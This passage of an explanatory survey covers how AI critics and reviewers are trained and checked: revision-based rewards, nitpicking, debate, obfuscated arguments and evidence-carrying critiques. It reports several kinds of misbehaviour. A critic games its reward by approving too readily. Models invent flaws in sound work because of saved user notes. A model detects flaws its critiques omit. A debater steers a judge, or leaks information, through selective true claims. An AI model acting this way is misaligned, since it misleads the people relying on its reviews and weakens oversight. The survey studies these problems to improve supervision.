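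The method also changed the model's priorities less than these counts suggest, because 11 of the 12 retrained versions made more applicable comments overall. Functional defects made up 17% of the original model's applicable comments and 23% of those from the 12 versions combined, so experience-aware training probably raised their share modestly. Comments on spacing became a little rarer, while those on naming did not clearly change. Lin and colleagues did not grade severity, and the earlier evidence on topics showed that a comment about a defect can still be trivial.

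CodeReviewer is tiny by current standards, and about half of its comments didn't apply to the code even after the best retraining. Giving better reviewers' comments more weight in training may still be useful. But a developer who can afford expert ratings could instead weight each comment by its importance, so that the model doesn't learn the trivial comments that experienced reviewers also write.

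### Scoring a critique by the revision it produces

Another way to judge a critique is to revise the work in response and check whether it improved, which avoids asking anyone whether a criticism is important. Many older benchmarks instead checked only whether the critic correctly called a solution right or wrong. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people grade critiques from one such benchmark. The critic's verdict was correct in 81% of cases, but nearly a third of the critiques with correct verdicts were of low quality.

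In RealCritic, a model critiques a solution to a maths or multiple-choice question and then corrects it, and the critique counts as good if the corrected answer is right. A model can score well by ignoring the solution and answering the question from scratch, so Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and added a check to limit this. The same model still writes both the critique and the correction, so a high score partly reflects how well it solves problems.

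#### When the work can pass or fail

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to critique programs and uses another to revise them. The critic reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The second model, which doesn't change during training, then rewrites the program. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the new program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

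The function from the beginning should return separate lists but returns the same list several times. A critique that only asks for a better name scores 0, because the renamed function still fails the tests. A critique that points out the shared list scores 1 if the second model fixes it. Because the tests determine the score, nobody has to label how severe each problem is.

The table shows results on difficult programming problems. The middle columns give the share of all programs that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

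| Critic | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.9% |
| Untrained model | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| After learning from sample critiques | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |

After learning from sample critiques, the critic repaired more programs but also damaged more correct ones, so the total number of correct programs did not improve. Reinforcement learning increased repairs and reduced damage. With three rounds of critique and revision, 15.2% of the programs were correct.

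This reward discourages critiques that contain only nitpicks. Xie and colleagues train the critic by comparing several critiques of the same program. If only one of four critiques leads to a working program, the other three score below the group's average, and the critic learns to write fewer like them. But a critique that names the bug and adds ten nitpicks earns the same reward of 1 as one that names only the bug, provided the nitpicks don't cause new errors. The reward therefore gives the critic no reason to leave out harmless nitpicks once it has named the bug, which is acceptable when another model reads the critique but a problem when a person does.

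The tests also define importance narrowly. A critique that exposes a security hole gets no credit if no test checks for that hole. If a program has two serious bugs, a critique that finds only one may also get no credit, because the program still fails.

Rewarding only the result of a revision can also make a critic too reluctant to object. *Critique-RL* (2025) tried several rewards based on a model's answers before and after the critique, and found them insufficient. In one case the critic became overly conservative and encouraged the model to keep its answer. A likely reason is that advice to change a correct answer can only do harm, so a critic that can't reliably tell right from wrong earns more reward by approving. *Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. *RefCritic* (2025) similarly rewards a critic both for judging the solution correctly and for leading to a better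 one.

The score also depends on the reviser. *ReCrit* (2026), which is about training the model that receives the criticism, points out that checking the final answer can't distinguish a model that stayed wrong because the question was too hard from one that abandoned a right answer after a bad objection. A reviser that accepts every objection makes false alarms look very harmful, while one that resists objections makes good critiques look useless. Evaluators who compare critics this way should therefore use the same reviser for all of them, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second reviser.

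#### When there is no test to pass

Most writing can't be graded with a pass-or-fail test, so *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses preferences to score critiques. A model revises its answer five times in response to a critique, and a model judge compares each revision with the original, once in each order. The "critique utility" is the average score across these comparisons, where a win for the revision counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

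Trivial criticisms can earn full credit with this score, because it measures how often the revision is better, not how much better it is. If one critique leads to five revisions that correct a dangerous medical claim, and another leads to five that replace an awkward phrase, both have a utility of 100% as long as the judge prefers the revision every time.

The published results are consistent with this problem. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the revised answers from 1 to 10. The figures below are for their critic based on the small model Llama 2 7B:

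| Task | Utility before and after training | Quality of revised answers before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 83.5% → 90.4% | 7.16 → 7.28 |
| Mathematics | 60.1% → 70.7% | 4.03 → 4.45 |

In dialogue, the gain in utility was about two-thirds as large as in mathematics, but the gain in quality was less than a third as large. Many of the extra wins in dialogue may therefore have been small improvements. High utility also doesn't show that the critique caused the improvement. When the models revised their own dialogue answers without a separate critic, the judge preferred the revision about 75% of the time.

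Scoring critiques by revision still has an advantage over asking a judge which critique looks better. When Yu and colleagues trained a critic on a judge's preferences, its overall utility rose only from 70.8% to 72.3%, compared with 81.1% when they trained it on revisions. A critic trained to maximise utility should score well on it, but the critics trained on revisions also led to more correct answers on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and question answering. Developers could keep this advantage and discourage trivia by rewarding the size of the improvement, if they can find a judge that measures it reliably.

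#### Spoiling critiques one property at a time

None of these experiments isolates what makes a critique valuable, because training changes a critic in many ways at once. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, came closer by damaging good critiques in controlled ways. In their project, a model drafts a detailed caption for a video, a trained expert writes a critique of the caption's errors and how to fix them, and the model revises the caption. The expert must rewrite the critique until the revised caption is fully accurate.

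The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the experts' critiques in three ways, and trained a model on each version. In the inaccurate version, Gemini replaced a correct point with a wrong one, or invented a flaw in a caption that had none. In the incomplete version, it removed a necessary correction. In the third, it kept the complaint but removed the fix, so "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white".

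| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Picks the better caption | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| No fix | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

The caption and critique scores measure similarity to the experts' text. Every kind of damage to the critiques made the model much worse, and after training on inaccurate critiques it picked the better of two captions no more often than chance. The ranking of the three versions is less informative than the overall drop, because the three kinds of damage may not have been equally large. For example, the inaccurate version also affected captions that needed no correction.

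Cen and colleagues did not vary the importance of the points in a critique. Their incomplete version removed a correction regardless of whether it concerned the main subject or a background detail, and no version added correct but trivial points. The same method could easily test the effects of importance and trivia by training one model on critiques missing their most important correction, another on critiques missing their least important one, and a third on critiques with added nitpicks. If the nitpicks did little harm, developers could worry less about them in training data, though human readers would still find them a nuisance.

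### Why critics raise too much

One cause of excess criticism is that developers often use computation to find flaws but use little to check them. When E3 received more computation, it raised four more concerns per paper, and its overcritique rate did not improve. The self-revision results on CR-Bench suggest that whether a second look adds noise depends on what the critic is told to look for.

Another cause is a reward or search rule that favours length. Force Sampling Beam Search gives credit for each additional passage and makes the critic start another comment before there is any sign of another flaw in the code. The search still worked fairly well because the reward model could reject bad comments afterwards. When McAleese and colleagues used the same search and reward model with ordinary ChatGPT, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. This suggests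 that a good filter can't fully make up for a critic that generates poor comments.

Critics can also exaggerate through stock phrasing. McAleese and colleagues publish three sample critiques, and all three end by saying that the issues must or need to be fixed, including one that reports at least one bug that doesn't exist. Readers can't judge severity from a closing line that appears regardless of what the critic found, so developers could remove it without losing information.

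Finally, a critic may be harsh because of something a user said in an unrelated conversation. Many AI agents keep notes about their users across sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) simulated users who described a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam or a report that someone had approved without checking, and were frustrated that people had reassured them instead of correcting them. Five Claude models could write notes about these conversations, and about 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work.

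The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions and asked the models for feedback on 40 sound arguments. Without the notes, every model claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of the arguments. With the notes, the models responded to the users' request to catch errors by inventing flaws much more often: in 65% of the arguments for Claude Sonnet 5, 61% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8.

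The notes had a smaller effect on the grading of olympiad mathematics proofs. All five models lowered their grades for strong proofs, but the largest drop was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. A harsh grader may find less to object to in a proof, because each step either follows or doesn't, while almost any other argument is open to some objection. If so, this kind of harshness will do the most damage in reviews of papers and designs, where it is also hardest to show that an objection is unfounded.

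Asking for gentler feedback doesn't solve the problem, because notes saved from users' requests for kindness after a painful event made most of the models overlook more mistakes. Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. A note would be safer if it recorded which piece of work the user was talking about, though a model may still apply it too widely. A developer can check for this by giving the critic the same sound and flawed work with and without its saved notes.

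## What this means for supervising AI with AI critics

Some people use a critic because they can't judge the work alone. They have limited attention and, unlike an expert, can't rank the alleged flaws, so they have to trust the critic's ranking.

Suppose a manager has an hour to decide whether to release a program that an AI agent wrote. A critic lists twenty flaws, and each takes ten minutes to check. An experienced programmer could pick out the six that look most serious, but the manager will probably check the first six. If the one serious flaw is fifteenth on the list, the manager will release the program with that flaw, even though every criticism was correct and the review left nothing out.

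A supervisor who checks that each criticism is correct can still be misled. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an AI system can steer the person relying on it while making only accurate claims, by choosing which claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The supervisor therefore also needs a way to check how much each criticism matters. Debate between AI models can provide this, as can critiques that include checkable evidence, but both are useful mainly for work whose errors can be traced to a particular step.

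### Critiques as an aid to human judges

Two years before CriticGPT, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, then list every flaw they could find in the summary. Some people also saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws.

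That figure includes many trivial flaws. The largest increase was in minor flaws, although people also found more major and critical ones. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws found with assistance were unimportant or nit-picky.

A second result is better evidence that critiques help with supervision. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they hid. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The critiques didn't make them much more gullible, since the writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

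Even with help, people missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. The task was also fairly easy, taking at most about ten minutes, so these readers could check the model's critiques against the passage. The experiment doesn't show how well critiques help people who can't check them.

### What a model can detect but doesn't say

A critic can help people only with the problems its critiques describe. To find out whether models detect flaws that their critiques leave out, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In the first, the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers take the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, people grade how severe the flaws are, and the researchers take the answer with the less severe flaws. If the first method picks better answers,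 the model is detecting problems that its critiques don't convey.

On summaries, the first method picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap didn't shrink as the models grew. The first method also did better on one type of logic puzzle at some model sizes, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. Some of the gap on summaries may not involve specific flaws. A model could learn that a certain writing style tends to go with poor answers without being able to say anything useful about a particular answer.

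A similar gap could exist for importance. A model might give a program a low score because of a security hole, but open its critique with a complaint about a function's name. The experiment with summaries can't reveal this, because people graded the severity. An evaluator could look for it as follows:

1. The model scores a piece of work and, separately, lists its flaws in order of importance.
2. A programmer makes several copies of the work and repairs a different flaw in each.
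3. The model scores each copy without seeing the critique.

A critique should put first the flaw whose repair raises the score most. Suppose a program scores 3 out of 10. Fixing the first flaw on the list, a badly named function, raises the score to 3.2, while fixing the fourth alone, a security hole, raises it to 7. The critique should have listed the security hole first. If the score is still well short of 10 after the programmer fixes everything on the list, the model may have lowered the score for something the critique leaves out.

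No study described here has run this test. The evaluator would need to make unrelated edits to measure how much the score moves by chance. If a program has two fatal flaws, repairing either one alone may not raise the score, so the evaluator would also have to repair flaws in pairs. The test also can't establish that the model's priorities are right, because a model that gives too much weight to function names could pass by criticizing them first.

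### When false alarms are worth it

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI accept over-sensitive checks in training but favour precision in reviewers that serve people, because people ignore noisy tools. The opposing argument is that some flaws do so much damage that catching one justifies a great many false alarms.

The expected-value rule supports the opposing case, but it assumes that someone checks every warning, and OpenAI argues that people won't. With the figures used earlier, a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes 10 more. Under the rule, a flaw that would waste 30,000 minutes (500 hours) justifies a warning even if only about 1 in 2,000 such warnings is correct.

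Suppose a strict critic gives 10 warnings a month. Eight are correct and save 300 minutes each, and two are false alarms. A lenient critic gives the same 10 warnings plus 100 more, of which 99 are false alarms and one identifies a severe flaw. If the reader ignores all 110 warnings as a result, the lenient critic has no value.

| | Severe flaw costs 30,000 minutes | Severe flaw costs 3,000 minutes |
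|---|---|---|
| Strict critic | +2,330 | +2,330 |
| Lenient critic, if the reader checks everything | +30,840 | +3,840 |
| Chance of a diligent reader needed for the lenient critic to win | 8% | 61% |

The lenient critic is better for the more damaging flaw unless the reader will almost certainly stop checking its warnings. For the less damaging flaw, it is better only if the reader will probably keep checking 110 warnings a month, most of them wrong. OpenAI's preference for precision therefore makes sense for everyday code review, but less so for rare flaws that could cause a disaster. A team can also avoid part of this tradeoff by sending doubtful but serious warnings to an automated test first, so that people see only the ones the test can't rule out.

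A drawback of high precision is that the critic's silence is weaker evidence that a change is safe. If 10% of code changes contain a serious bug and the critic catches a third of them, a change that passes without comment still has about a 7% chance of containing one. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

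False alarms are also more acceptable in training, where no person reads the warnings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. This argument is strongest when false alarms are random. If a critic consistently marks answers down for the same trivial reason, the model will learn to avoid whatever gets marked down. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may become overly cautious or stylised. A critic that is over-sensitive to possible serious flaws may therefore be harmless in training, but one that habitually nitpicks probably isn't.

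### Several AI reviewers are not several opinions

If a supervisor doesn't trust one AI critic's ranking, asking two more helps less than it seems to, because AI reviewers tend to raise the same points. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and checked whether both made the same point about the same thing. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

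These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the AI reviews were about half as long. If two reviews with nine criticisms each share three, 3 of the 81 possible pairs match, or about 4%. If two reviews with four criticisms each share three, 3 of 16 pairs match, or 19%. The shorter reviews share three-quarters of their criticisms and the longer ones a third, so the real difference is probably a factor of two or three rather than seven. The researchers also limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper, which could lead even independent reviewers to choose the same main points.

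Another of the study's results better shows what extra AI reviewers add. On average, one AI reviewer raised 36% of the human criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, and three together raised 59%. If the three had missed points independently, they would have raised about 74%. Some of the shortfall must come from flaws that are hard for any reviewer to spot, but some probably comes from weaknesses the AI reviewers share.

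A supervisor therefore learns less when three AI critics rank the same flaw first than when three people do. A panel of both AI and human critics should do better. Criticisms from an AI reviewer and a human matched in 5% of pairs, close to the figure for two humans, so replacing one human reviewer with an AI reduces a panel's variety only slightly.

### What model judges overlook

Developers often use a model judge to check a critic, but judges may be poor at noticing what a review leaves out. The best evidence comes from medicine, where AI systems now draft notes from recordings of consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) copied accurate notes and put one error in each copy. They removed a fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. Judges then scored the accurate and altered notes against the transcript.

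The researchers measured how reliably eight kinds of judge scored the flawed note below the accurate one, where 0.5 is chance. Their reliability was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or combining several judges' votes didn't make omissions usefully detectable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this seems to be a weakness of models rather than of reviewing in general.

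Giving the judge something specific to look for helped. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it detected 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate ones. A cheaper version that did everything in one step detected 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

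These figures may not carry over to reviews of papers or code. Omissions are probably harder to judge in a review, because a transcript contains the missing fact but a paper doesn't come with a list of its flaws. An evaluator could list what each main claim depends on, such as a fair baseline or clean test data, and check each item in the paper and then in the review. Zhang and colleagues' separate search for missed concerns is a step in this direction, since it doesn't rely on a judge noticing gaps from the review alone.

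#### Shared blind spots in grading importance

Models have trouble grading importance as well. When two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18. Two models using a written rubric reached 0.66. The rubric may not account for all of the improvement, because the second comparison used a different pair of models and different details.

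Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. If a critic raises the particle-physics objection described earlier and the judge doesn't know the field's norms either, the judge will call the objection significant and the critic will get credit for a nitpick. If neither model recognises a serious flaw as serious, leaving it out won't lower the critic's score. Adding a third model with the same knowledge gap would make the score look more reliable without making it more accurate.

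People who know the subject therefore still have to check some of the grades. Fox and colleagues had a clinician from outside the study apply the rubric to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades. Nine grades matched, and the other three differed by one grade. The agreement is encouraging, but 12 findings is a very small sample.

### Debate

Debate makes it easier to check whether a critique is important because it gives each AI model an incentive to attack the weakest point that matters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

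"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A remark about Bali's beaches would have wasted Alice's turn, because it couldn't have ruled Bali out. The judge never sees all the arguments for and against each place. If both models play well, the single line of argument they follow is evidence about the arguments they didn't make, just as one game between strong chess players suggests which of them is better.

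A mathematical example shows how this can work for a claim too large for the judge to check. Suppose one model claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, slightly too many. It must also say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They repeat this for about 20 rounds, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. An opponent that picks a half with a correct count loses, so it has an incentive to attack only the part on which the false total depends.

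In ordinary arguments, people can also dispute whether the conclusion depends on a given step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading as a whole. They responded by letting the debaters also argue about which answer the claims support. Debaters can then contest how important a claim is, but the judge may still misjudge its importance.

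#### Whether debate helps in practice

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they acknowledge that only experiments can show where this holds. The results so far are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technical developments. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer.

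Model judges benefited less consistently. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues studied a simpler arrangement, in which one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them; neither was true in the other two.

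Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes the exchange itself will expose which flaws matter. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, where a model could learn not to make claims that an opponent can easily refute, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test that.

#### Flaws that nobody can locate

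Debate also fails if both sides can tell that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it, so it can't be factored. The honest debater can prove the conclusion is false, but can't say which of the two claims is wrong without finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, but they found they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

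This is an extreme case of a critic detecting a flaw without being able to state it. The flaw makes the answer wrong, but the critic can say at most that there must be a flaw somewhere. A judge who demands a specific criticism will therefore side with the wrong answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither model can locate the mistake, the prover can't show that any of the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, so the estimator wins. In code review, this means that an author who can't provide convincing tests loses, even if the reviewer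 can't point to a bug.

However, the method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent steps are all right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, it has only about a 37% chance. Few people could distinguish these two cases by judging a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for a correct argument only if it is "stable", meaning that small changes in the steps' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. They have since changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem of an early preprint.

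The result is a mathematical proof about idealised debaters and judges, so how well real models can play this game is still unknown. It is also more useful to a supervisor than to an author, because it shows that the work shouldn't be trusted but not what the author needs to fix.

A debate can reach the right verdict and still allow the kind of steering described at the start of this section. In a mathematical model of debate, Holland and colleagues show that a debater can shift each of its estimates by too little to lose the debate, while revealing information about an unrelated question. The total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result concerns the information in a transcript, and they haven't shown that it would mislead real readers. They propose a check for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which limits the problem but gives the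 judge more work.

### Critiques that carry their own evidence

A more direct approach is to require a critic to attach evidence that a less capable reader can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such evidence a witness. It might be a counterexample to one step of a proof or an input that makes a program fail. Someone who couldn't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that a counterexample works. For the function that should return separate lists, the witness is a short test that changes one list and shows that the others change too.

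Marro and colleagues used this idea to compare eight models on mathematics. Each model wrote questions, answered the other models' questions and criticised their answers. A panel of models decided whether each criticism was valid, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science settled the cases where the panel disagreed. A critic won only if at least one of its claims identified a material error, so criticisms that were only about style lost. Judges could also reject a critique for making too many claims.

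Checking the criticisms was much easier than answering the questions. When a single model settled every dispute, the ranking of the eight models barely changed, even when the judge was GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of them. This suggests that people could use such critiques to supervise models that are better at mathematics than they are.

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues estimate how often this happens by comparing pairs of answers to the same question, where no critic had refuted either answer. In 4.2% of these pairs, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one must have been wrong. The figure was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. These are minimum error rates, because two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

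A witness also proves that an error exists, but not necessarily that it matters. A counterexample to one step of a proof is trivial if the author can drop that step and still reach the conclusion. In the mathematics experiment, the judges had to decide whether an error was material. To make importance checkable too, the critic would have to show what follows from the error. For a program, a failing test does this if it covers something users need. For a scientific paper, a critic that alleges data leakage could rerun the main analysis without the contaminated data and report how much the result changes.

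For many serious criticisms, nobody can tell from the paper how much the flaw affected the result. If a medical study has no control group, a reader can easily confirm that, but can't work out how a control group would have changed the result. Someone who knows the field still has to judge how much the omission matters.
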